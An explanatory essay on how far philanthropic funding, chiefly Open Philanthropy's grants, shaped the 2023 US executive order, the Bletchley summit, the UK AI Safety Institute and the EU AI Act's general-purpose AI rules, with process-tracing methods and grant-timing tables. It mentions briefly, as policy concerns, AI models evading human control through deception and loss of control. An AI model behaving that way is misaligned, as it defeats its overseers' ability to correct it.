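# How far philanthropically funded ideas and people shaped the AI policies of 2023

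## The policies of 2023 and the donors said to have shaped them

In the last quarter of 2023, governments on both sides of the Atlantic adopted four policies aimed wholly or partly at the most capable AI models. President Joe Biden signed an executive order. Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park and opened a state institute to test models, and European Union negotiators agreed on rules for what EU law calls general-purpose AI. For about eight years before that, a small number of wealthy donors had paid for research, think tanks and fellowships on AI governance because they feared the technology could cause a catastrophe. Journalists, officials and the donors have argued since October 2023 over how much the donors' money shaped these policies.

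### The four policies

Biden signed the US order on 30 October 2023. Most of it had little to do with catastrophe. Only the first of the eight principles in the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) concerns safety and security, and the others cover matters such as competition, workers, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The part at issue here concerns "dual-use foundation models", meaning very large models that are good at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to be. The order's examples of such tasks include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. Developers of the largest models had to report to the government on their training runs and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).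 The order's nearest federal counterpart in late 2026 is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Trump and six AI companies signed that September, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

Britain convened the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to work out next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed a joint declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, plus some narrow systems with dangerous abilities. It says such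 models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as special worries. It also addresses bias, privacy and fairness. The declaration created no legal duties, but it committed the signatories to cooperate on research. According to a government statement to the UK Parliament, the summit's other results included a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The declaration still stands in late 2026, and governments have since held successor summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

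Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the UK AI Safety Institute on the summit's second day. The Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building a team to evaluate models, became the permanent institute and kept its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's main job as testing new frontier models before and after release, for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely", which the government called extreme and most unlikely. The institute got priority access to a new public supercomputer but no power to block a release. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and is still testing the leading companies' models in late 2026.

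The EU's provisions are the only ones of the four that are binding law today. They form a chapter of the AI Act, which mostly regulates uses of AI, such as in hiring or policing. The chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. Every provider must document its models and give information to the firms that build on them, though the requirements are lighter for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on the Act on 8 December 2023. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and the GPAI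 provisions have applied since 2 August 2025. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed many of the Act's other requirements, but it left the GPAI provisions in effect and moved more enforcement to the European Commission's AI Office.

### How the rules pick out the largest models

The US order and the EU Act both identified the largest models by the amount of computation used to train them. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The US order set its main threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

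A top AI chip of 2023 had a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at that speed would perform 10^19 a second. They would reach the American figure in nearly four months and the European one in about twelve days.

Regulators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It is only a rough proxy for danger, since better methods get more ability out of the same computation. It also helps in studying influence, because one can look for who first proposed a threshold at a particular power of ten, while a general worry about AI safety could have reached a government from anywhere.

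### The donors and what they feared

Open Philanthropy was by far the largest of the donors. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). AI was one of its many causes, which also included malaria, farm animals and housing. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and dated the start of its AI safety grants to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Matsakis (2023) in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

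Coefficient Giving's reasoning for those grants rests on two arguments, one about stakes and one about incentives. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that he thought a low probability of a really big outcome was enough to justify attention, even when the subject struck most people as odd. The second argument is that a company that makes its models more capable collects the reward itself and soon, while the risks are uncertain, may be years off and fall largely on other people. Coefficient Giving concludes that competing firms will spend too little on safety, and that philanthropy should fill the gap.

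The fear most closely associated with these donors is loss of control, in which AI systems exceed human abilities while pursuing aims that nobody intended or can correct. Another is misuse, above all help with biological weapons. Both appear in the US order's list of dangerous capabilities and in the Bletchley Declaration, which is one reason people suspect the donors had influence. But the overlap alone does not show where a government got these fears, because by 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies were also voicing them in public.

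Many of the people involved came out of effective altruism, a movement based on using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Its early causes were mostly global poverty, disease and animal welfare. Some adherents then took up longtermism, the view that preventing catastrophes that could cut off humanity's future should come before nearer causes. Many of them went on to work in AI safety, often at the AI companies. The movement and the donors overlap but are distinct. Berger said that the label has "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement, but also that his organisation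 funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns and makes grants. The physicist Max Tegmark, the programmer Jaan Tallinn and others founded it in 2014. It is best known for its open letter of March 2023, which called for AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk paid for its first round of research grants, and Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, later gave it far more. Matsakis noted that Open Philanthropy also supplied part of its funding.

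Tallinn, who made his fortune as one of the engineers behind Skype, is a major donor in his own right, largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking programme. He was an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Critics emphasise these ties to the industry. Another large backer, Sam Bankman-Fried, dropped out when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, before any of the four policies existed.

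The organisations and people who took money from such donors can be called the funded network, though the term does not imply that they coordinated. It is not always clear who belongs to it. In October 2023 Matsakis described several new Washington think tanks that had links to effective altruism but quite different sources of money. Rethink Priorities, a grantee of Open Philanthropy, funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded an effective altruism student group at Harvard, said he was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had anonymous backers from technology and finance, and its director had once been active in the movement but was now distancing himself from it. A policy could therefore reflect the movement's ideas without owing anything to the big donors' grants, so it is unsafe to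 infer the funding from the ideas.

### The dispute

The public argument started in earnest in mid-October 2023, about two weeks before Biden signed the order, when Politico published an investigation of Open Philanthropy's presence in Washington. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised the findings for Fortune. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three chief lieutenants on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing system that would require developers to get government permission for certain models. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and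 Homeland Security. Politico described a "powerful influence network" that was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. Critics of the network feared that this would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would bind technology companies.

The arrangement was legal. Lazzaro pointed to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows nonprofits to cover the pay of people on temporary government assignments. It was also small compared with ordinary corporate lobbying, on which five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million in 2022. None of the four policies was an act of Congress, so the fellows in senators' offices, the most striking of Politico's examples, are only indirectly relevant to them. The fellows in federal departments were closer to the US order, but a post in a department does not by itself show that someone took part in the drafting.

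Remco Zwetsloot, who runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that trains and places many of the fellows, answered for the grantees. Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship programme and provided almost $3 million for its 2022 class, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, which interviewed him. Zwetsloot said that the idea grew out of his earlier work recruiting for a think tank, that Open Philanthropy incubated the project because he had no nonprofit at first, and that he ran it independently. He said Horizon takes no policy positions, leaves the agenda to the fellows and their host offices, and turns down donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. He said the real problem is that government cannot find enough people who understand the technology, and that the fellowship helps to supply them.

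This is a fair reply to the charge that donors give orders. It is a weaker reply to the subtler worry that a donor can shape policy just by choosing which sort of expert gets trained and placed. Zwetsloot said that Horizon looks for a variety of perspectives among its fellows, but his word can't establish whether it finds them.

Critics quoted by Politico in 2023 had feared that the network would spare AI companies from regulation. In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made the opposite complaint, blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). The figure came from the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups, traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and called the result a top-down movement. The student and blogger Matthew Adelstein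 thought the reality "more fragmented and less sinister". Open Philanthropy replied that it supports thoughtful, nonpartisan work on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits. By September 2026 the Pentagon was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", Forlini reported. Sacks's claim was about opinion polls, so even if it were right, it would be little evidence of who wrote the policies of 2023.

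The donors themselves say their funding had large effects. Coefficient Giving writes that it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". When Smith asked whether organisations such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group that Coefficient Giving funds, would exist without philanthropy, Berger replied that this infrastructure "clearly would not". He was talking about research groups, which is far from claiming that an executive order would not exist without philanthropy. Grantmakers and opponents of regulation agree that the money mattered, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A grantmaker that hopes to attract other donors has a reason to believe in its own impact, and an opponent of regulation has a reason to attribute regulation to a few rich men.

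The four policies had different authors and went through different procedures, so a donor could have mattered a great deal to one and hardly at all to another. The argument over the donors has mostly been about whether they had influence, without distinguishing between the policies. The question for each policy is how far it drew on work that these donors funded, and whether that can be known.

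## What would show that funded work influenced a policy

The claim that a donor influenced a policy may mean any of four things: that the money determined whether the government acted at all, sped up a step that was coming anyway, changed the wording of a rule, or helped determine who works in the office that applies it. Each claim needs different evidence, and proving one often provides little support for the others.

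To see the differences in an example outside AI, suppose a donor worried about carbon monoxide pays a think tank to study gas boilers in rented homes. The think tank's engineer recommends that landlords fit an alarm within three metres of every boiler. A year later, the housing ministry issues a rule that requires exactly this, and the engineer takes a job at the inspectorate that enforces it.

If the ministry would never have acted without the study, the rule exists because of the study. If the ministry would have acted two years later, after the next fatal accident, the study's effect was a speed-up that gave tenants two extra years of alarms. The ministry may instead have already been drafting a rule that let landlords put the alarm in the hallway, in which case the study changed the wording. Or the study may have had no effect on the rule, and the donor's only effect was to give the inspectorate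 someone who understands boilers. A speed-up can also determine whether a rule exists at all, as it would here if an election fell within the two years and the winning party opposed new duties on landlords.

Researchers who study lobbying have left the term "influential" vague, so they could agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about whether a group was influential. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, describes a case study of an oil companies' forum that had opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The fund was never set up, and the forum also got decisions moved to the international level, as it wanted. The case study still concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür answered that a group could be called highly influential if it achieved its aims.

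### From money to text

Any influence donors have on a policy is usually indirect. They pay for work, the work reaches an official, and the official uses some of it in the policy's text. Each of these links can be missing. An engineer who did a funded study might have done it anyway, for another funder or in her spare time. The official might have read it only after the ministry had decided. Or the study might have convinced the official, who then lost the argument to the colleague who wrote the final version.

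In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1997) recommends testing every link in a causal chain, and also the shortcuts across it. A chain with three links yields six hypotheses. Here, the three links run from money to the work, from the work to an official, and from the official to the policy text. One shortcut runs from money straight to an official, as when a donor pays the salary of someone working in a ministry. Another runs from the work to the text, as when a rule repeats a study's phrasing and nobody knows how it got there. The sixth hypothesis is the whole claim, from money to text.

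The intermediate steps matter because they leave their own evidence. Van Evera's example in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory* is the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs by setting off fires around the world. If it did, sediment from that time should contain soot everywhere.

Doubts about the links also add up. An investigator who is 80% sure of each of the three links, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 51% sure of the whole chain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). Strong evidence for one link can't make up for weak evidence for another. For example, a perfect match between the study and the rule doesn't help establish whether the study would have been done without the donor.

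### Influence that the outcome did not need

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the funded work. Estimating it requires specifying whether to remove the study itself or only the donor's money. A rule might not exist without a study, but another foundation might have paid for the same study if this donor had not. In that case, the study could have had a very large influence even though the donor had none.

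A harder case is overdetermination, where more than one cause is sufficient. Suppose that the fire service sent the ministry the same proposal in the same month, and that either document would have been enough to produce the rule. Without either one of them, the other would still have produced it. By the counterfactual test, then, neither influenced whether there was a rule, although the ministry had no other reason to write one. So "it would have happened anyway" can be true of each cause separately without showing that none of them mattered.

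Evaluators use a looser idea, contribution, for such cases. Mayne's *Making causal claims* defines a contributory cause as a necessary part of a package of causes that together were sufficient. Such a package might consist of the study, a minister looking for a safety measure to announce, and a gap in the ministry's timetable. The study would be necessary to this package even if another package, with the fire service's letter in place of the study, would also have been sufficient. But the package must be the one that produced the policy, so the study contributed nothing if the official threw it away unread and worked from the letter.

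*Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) proposes a way to judge whether a programme contributed to a result when an experiment isn't possible. The evaluator sets out how the programme should produce the result, checks whether this happened, and looks for other possible causes. A later version, which BCcampus lists, has six steps and introduces rival explanations at the second, before the evaluator has gathered any evidence. The evaluator later sets out the claim and the challenges to it, then looks for more evidence and revises the claim.

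This produces a reasoned case that the programme played a part, but does not show how large that part was. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* similarly warns that a related method can reveal how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention. To estimate that, the investigator needs information from outside the chain, such as what the ministry was already planning, what the fire service had sent, and what governments did in countries where nobody had paid for a study. Formulas for dividing credit, such as Shapley values, need the same information.

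### Four tests for a causal claim

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the traces that each rival explanation predicts. Van Evera judges each prediction by its certainty, meaning how sure we can be that the trace would exist if the claim were true, and its uniqueness, meaning how hard it would be to explain the trace in some other way. Combining high and low values of each gives four tests, and political scientists still use his names for them. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) also worked out what each result implies for the rival explanations.

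| Test | Possible evidence in the alarm case | If investigators find it | If they establish that it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The ministry and the think tank gave similar reasons for wanting alarms | The claim gains a little and its rivals lose a little | The claim loses a little and its rivals gain a little |
| Hoop | The ministry had access to the study's findings before it settled the wording | The claim survives, and its rivals lose somewhat | The claim is dead, and its rivals gain somewhat |
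| Smoking gun | The ministry's draft repeats a peculiar arithmetical mistake from the study | The claim has strong support, and its rivals lose a lot | The claim loses somewhat, and its rivals gain somewhat |
| Doubly decisive | A complete and reliable drafting log attributes the three-metre clause to the study | The claim is established and its rivals are out | The claim is dead, and its rivals gain a lot |

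Each test applies to one claim at a time. A copied mistake would be excellent evidence that the study affected the wording, but it would not show whether the ministry had already decided to require alarms. Similarly, the hoop test in the table applies only to claims of influence on the wording. Failing it would not count against a claim that the donor had affected the staffing of the inspectorate.

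Collier warns against treating the categories as rigid, using the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse's trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. The knife proves that he planned to harm the horse if such knives are exceptionally unusual, but it is only a straw in the wind if they are a bit odd. Likewise, the match between the study and the three-metre rule means a lot if the engineer arrived at the figure through her own experiments, but very little if every boiler manual in the country recommends it. Even the copied mistake would be weak evidence if both authors had taken it from the same old manual.

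Doubly decisive tests are rare in social science. Collier suggests that investigators can sometimes combine weaker tests into one, as Holmes does when he rules out two suspects and only the horse remains. This approach is less promising for policies than for murders, because several causes of a policy can work together. Showing that the ministry used the study does not show that the fire service had no influence. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepted the general point that rival explanations need not exclude one another, and credited the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing it.

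One way to avoid the problem is to rewrite the explanations so that they exclude one another. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, suggest a scale such as "mainly the study", "both about equally" and "mainly the fire service". They admit that the investigator then has to define "mainly", which can be difficult.

### Weighing evidence with odds

Most evidence about influence falls somewhere between a straw in the wind and a smoking gun, so it helps to have a way of talking about degrees. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, provides one:

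**posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence given influence) / P(evidence given no influence)**

The prior odds are the odds that the funded work influenced the policy before the investigator considers the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Each P is the probability of finding the evidence if the words in its brackets were true.

Suppose an investigator initially sees a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the study influenced the rule's wording. She then discovers that the rule and the study give the same distance, three metres. If the study did influence the wording, she puts the chance of such a match at 60%, since the ministry might have borrowed the idea and changed the number. If it did not, she puts the chance at 10%, since the ministry's own staff could have picked many other distances. The match is six times as likely if the study had influence, so her odds rise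 to 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%.

A colleague who began at even odds would end at 86% on the same evidence, and one who began at 1 to 20 would end at 23%. Fairfield and Charman mention several ways to handle this, including repeating the calculation with different prior odds and reporting only the ratio so that readers can apply their own.

A bigger difficulty is that the 10% in the example depends on the rival explanation. Fairfield and Charman insist on comparing a claim with concrete rivals, and "no influence" is not specific enough to be one. If the ministry's staff chose the distance themselves, 10% may be about right. If the ministry followed the fire service, which had also asked for three metres, a match is just as likely as it would be if the ministry had followed the study. The ratio is then 1, and the match does not help us choose between those two explanations.

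Fairfield and Charman's own example is Chile's abolition in 2005 of a tax subsidy that favoured the rich. Fairfield argued that the right-wing opposition accepted the reform because the president had publicly linked the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign, and the right would have lost votes by resisting. People in the governing coalition told her that the right's resistance had ruled out the same reform several times before. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony a thousand times more likely on her explanation than on the rival view that Chile's institutions encouraged consensus, because those institutions had not changed in the meantime. But they judged it only about twice as likely on her explanation as on another rival, that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by then.

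The formula also helps the investigator avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an official says that the ministry relied on the study, and the investigator thinks the official would be five times as likely to say this if it were true. Multiplying the odds of 6 to 4 by five gives 30 to 4, or 88%. A newspaper then reports the same thing, but its unnamed source was the same official. Because the official was already telling people this, the story was about as likely to appear whether or not it was true. Its ratio is therefore close to 1, and the probability should stay at 88%. Multiplying by five again would wrongly raise the odds to 150 to 4, or 97%.

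In general, the probability of the second item has to take the first as known:

**P(first and second given influence) = P(first given influence) × P(second given influence and the first)**

The same goes for the probabilities given no influence. Two people can count as one source in this sense even if neither repeats the other. For her research on Chile, Fairfield interviewed a finance ministry official and the former president, who gave similar accounts. She and Charman treated the two interviews as a single piece of evidence because the men had presumably talked a good deal and come to share an analysis. Five members of one drafting team may likewise provide little more evidence than one member would.

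Political scientists disagree about how much this arithmetic helps. Fairfield and Charman, who favour it, concede that numbers can make vague judgements look precise, and that when the evidence is mixed, a small change in the numbers may reverse the conclusion. They would want a ratio of about a thousand before calling evidence decisive, and note that one published illustration of a smoking gun had a ratio of only four. They also think the four named tests are unnecessary, since evidence differs in degree rather than in type.

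*Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks 2020) concluded that Bayesian process tracing in its current state introduces more bias than it corrects. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Fairfield and co-authors, 2021) replied that the method can strengthen qualitative research, and tried to clarify how to handle several hypotheses at once. For policies that a few people drafted largely in private, the worry that investigators would invent the probabilities seems justified. Bayes' rule is still useful without numbers, because it makes an investigator ask how likely the evidence would have been if the funding had made no difference.

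### Obstacles to proof

Donors have good reason to fund people who already agree with them. The donor in the example may have picked the engineer because she had campaigned for alarms for ten years. If so, the grant did not shape her opinion, though it may have let her work on the subject full time. Similarly, a minister who has already decided on alarms may invite the think tank to a meeting because it will support that decision. The meeting, the footnote in a ministry paper and even the engineer's new job would then be results of the decision rather than causes of it.

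This selection problem is a special case of Van Evera's warning that two things can vary together because a third causes both. Sales of mittens and snow blowers rise and fall together in the northern United States because winter causes both. Similarly, a widely shared fear of carbon monoxide could produce both a grant and a rule, even if the grant had no influence on the rule.

Selection can also hide influence. Dür notes that interest groups sometimes work by helping to determine who makes the decisions. If those officials agree with the group from their first day, a researcher looking for changes of mind will find nothing. Any influence that donors have through government fellowships could be of this kind. Dated records help with both sides of the problem, because they can show what the engineer wrote before the grant and what the minister said before the meeting. Researchers can also look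 at details on which an official is unlikely to have had an earlier opinion, such as a distance in metres.

Shared sources cause a similar confusion. The think tank and the ministry may both have read the same international standard or consulted the same professor. In a small field, a few experts may write the reports, advise the companies and answer officials' questions, so an idea appears in several places at once and no document records where it started.

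Secrecy makes missing evidence harder to interpret. Some historians hold that American leaders conspired to bring about the war with Spain in 1898 so that they could seize the Philippines. Others object that the leaders' diaries, private letters and official papers don't mention a plot, to which the first group replies that good conspirators leave no records. Van Evera argues that the two sides really disagree about how certain it is that a conspiracy would have left a trace. The same reasoning applies to funded influence, which need not involve a conspiracy. A study's absence from a ministry's published papers is weak evidence against influence if officials do not normally cite what they read, and stronger evidence if the ministry has released every draft and email.

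Dür therefore expects process tracing to underestimate influence, because the researcher is likely to miss whatever happened behind closed doors or before the formal process began. Another method, preference attainment, compares what a group wanted with what it got. Vannoni (2026) writes in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* that the field has recently been converging on this method. It can detect influence that left no visible trace, but Dür expects it to overestimate influence, since a group may get what it wanted without having caused it. It can also underestimate influence, because a group that lost may have prevented something it would have liked even less. Dür recommends combining methods with opposite biases, but the researcher must then decide what to do when the results conflict.

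The simplest method is to ask the people involved, but they have motives to misrepresent who had influence. Dür observes that associations exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents into organising. Officials like to present themselves as free of outside pressure. In European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain about the other's influence.

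Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "this person said X" and asking how likely the person would be to say it under each explanation. A think tank might well tell its donor that the ministry adopted its proposal after a single friendly meeting, so the claim is weak evidence of influence. A ministry's denial is also weak evidence, because the ministry might well deny being influenced either way. A think tank's admission that the ministry ignored it would be more informative, because the think tank had a motive to say the opposite.

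Luck makes successes especially hard to interpret. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, Teles and Schmitt (2011) compared two enormous campaigns in the United States, one for health care reform and one for limits on carbon emissions, that each lasted more than a decade. Congress passed the health reform in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They thought the difference might be mostly "dumb luck". Teles later said in Firetail's *A shield not a sword* that people almost always read too much into political victories. An investigator who studies only policies that passed will therefore tend to overestimate how much the advocates' skill mattered.

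Teles and Schmitt concluded that evaluating advocacy is a craft that depends on an evaluator who knows the politics and has the participants' trust. They thought it almost impossible to evaluate single projects, and advised funders to judge whole organisations over long periods. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* later offered a checklist of nine conditions, including effective champions and good timing, to help funders make that kind of judgement when choosing what to back. This advice suits a foundation deciding where its next grant should go, but is less help to an outsider who wants to know whether a particular clause came from a particular grantee. The outsider can check which rival explanations an expert considered and what evidence ruled them out, but not the expert's feel for the politics.

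## Grant records: who was paid, when and for what

Grant records help show whether funding led to particular work, the first step in tracing its influence on policy, and their dates can rule out some claims. Most of Open Philanthropy's grants left two sets of records. Open Philanthropy chose the recipients and posted a short description of each grant with its award date. The money usually came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which has its own website and files a tax return. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* covers July 2022 to June 2023, the last full tax year before the four policies. It shows about $321 million in grants for causes ranging from chicken welfare to syphilis vaccines.

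The two sets of records often agree to the dollar. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, received $5,160,000 in November 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*) and another $4,025,729 in April 2023 (Good Ventures, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*). Both amounts appear in the tax return. The records for two other large recipients are harder to reconcile.

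### Conflicting sums and dates

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, opened with $55 million, which Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates to January 2019. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports another $42 million for 2021. CSET also announced this increase, which it said brought its total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million.

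The donor's figures for 2021 differ. Open Philanthropy lists $8 million for January, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists $38.92 million for August. Adding the original $55 million gives $101.92 million, which fits CSET's total better than $55 million plus $42 million, although other donors could have made up the difference.

RAND, a large research institute that advises the US government, is a more important case because it received its money so close to the US order. Politico reported gifts of $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10 million in May. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a grant of $10.5 million in October 2023. The tax return lists all three as separate payments, along with a further $666,667. RAND therefore received about $26.7 million from Good Ventures in that tax year,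 compared with the $15.5 million Politico had reported.

The tax return puts all four payments before 30 June 2023, but Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and Open Philanthropy's page both date the $10.5 million gift to October, the month Biden signed the order. The tax return is probably the better guide to when RAND had the money, since it exists to record payments. The October date might reflect late paperwork. Open Philanthropy is unlikely to date grants simply by when it announces them, because it dated the CSET grant to January 2019 but announced it on 28 February, in Muehlhauser's *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019).

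A smaller discrepancy concerns the biosecurity gift, which Politico put at $10 million and Open Philanthropy at $14 million. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile compiled from tax filings, shows several more Good Ventures payments to RAND in the following year. Open Philanthropy may have enlarged the gift or paid it in instalments, but the filings do not show which gift each payment was for.

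### The timing test

Money that a donor awarded after a policy's text was settled cannot have caused that text. The table compares grant dates with the date of the US order, 30 October 2023, because it was the earliest of the four policies. A date range is the tax year in which Good Ventures paid the money.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million over five years | Launch | Open Philanthropy | Passes |
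| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support | Open Philanthropy | Passes |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.92 million over three years | General support | Open Philanthropy | Passes |
| January 2022 | Fellowship that became Horizon's first cohort | $2,869,940 | Fellows, some host organisations and running costs | Open Philanthropy | Passes |
| November 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5.16 million | General support | Open Philanthropy | Passes |
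| July 2022 to June 2023 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | $11,837,990 | General support | Good Ventures Foundation | Passes |
| July 2022 to June 2023 | Center for a New American Security | $1,533,869 | AI policy and governance | Good Ventures Foundation | Passes |
| July 2022 to June 2023 | Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, Berlin | $100,961 | Research on talent flows and semiconductors | Good Ventures Foundation | Passes |
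| April 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $4,025,729 | General support | Good Ventures | Passes |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | At its president's discretion | Politico | Passes |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million or $14 million | Biosecurity, at its president's discretion | Politico, Open Philanthropy | Passes |
| By June 2023, or October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | At its president's discretion | Good Ventures Foundation, Open Philanthropy | Passes on the tax date, doubtful on the website's |
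| October 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $1,866,559 | Exit grant | Open Philanthropy | Too late to matter |
| October 2024 | Centre for the Governance of AI | $2.5 million | General support | Good Ventures | Fails |

Good Ventures' later gifts to RAND also came too late to have influenced the 2023 order. They include $2.5 million in April 2024, listed in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, and $6 million that August, listed in *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. RAND's total receipts from Good Ventures therefore overstate the funding that could have influenced the order.

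This is a hoop test, so passing it means only that a grant hasn't been ruled out as an influence. A grant also needs time to produce results. Even if RAND had the $10.5 million by June 2023, a new training programme could hardly have produced people who shaped an order signed four months later. The $55 million for CSET, by contrast, had nearly five years to take effect.

Some early funding may have run out before the autumn of 2023. Open Philanthropy offered its first fellows placements of 6 or 12 months, starting in early or mid-2022, with a possible second term. A fellow who didn't serve a second term would have finished by about mid-2023. A test based on grant dates can also be too strict, because an organisation may hire people before an expected grant arrives.

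For Britain, the relevant cutoff may be earlier than the summit. The taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute was already recruiting in the summer of 2023, so a grant made that September could not explain the decision to create the taskforce. The 2024 grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford, came too late to affect any of the British decisions, but earlier support for the group could still matter. The tax return for the year to June 2023 lists no payment to GovAI or to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank on extreme risks. Either could have received money in another year, from another donor or through an intermediary.

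The same return contains little that connects Good Ventures with the EU's rules. The Berlin grant was for research on talent and chips, and the University of Pavia got $23,245 for a course on ethics, law and AI. The Paris Peace Forum got $450,000 for a "global commission on governing risks", which dealt with climate change. The Future of Life Institute campaigned over the AI Act, but it relied heavily on Buterin's money, so its funding for that work would probably not appear in a Good Ventures return.

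### What each type of grant implies about control

With general support, the recipient decides how to spend the money. The donor exerts power mainly by choosing the recipient and deciding whether to renew the grant, and this power grows with the recipient's dependence on the donor. Politico described CSET as almost entirely funded by Open Philanthropy. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* page lists $2 million for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity in November 2019, a small amount compared with Open Philanthropy's $55 million. Tessa Baker, then CSET's director of operations, said in The Hoya's *CSET Receives 42 Million Grant Set to Self Fund Through 2025* that the donor's trust in CSET to pursue the mission stated in the grant agreement was fundamental to expanding the grant.

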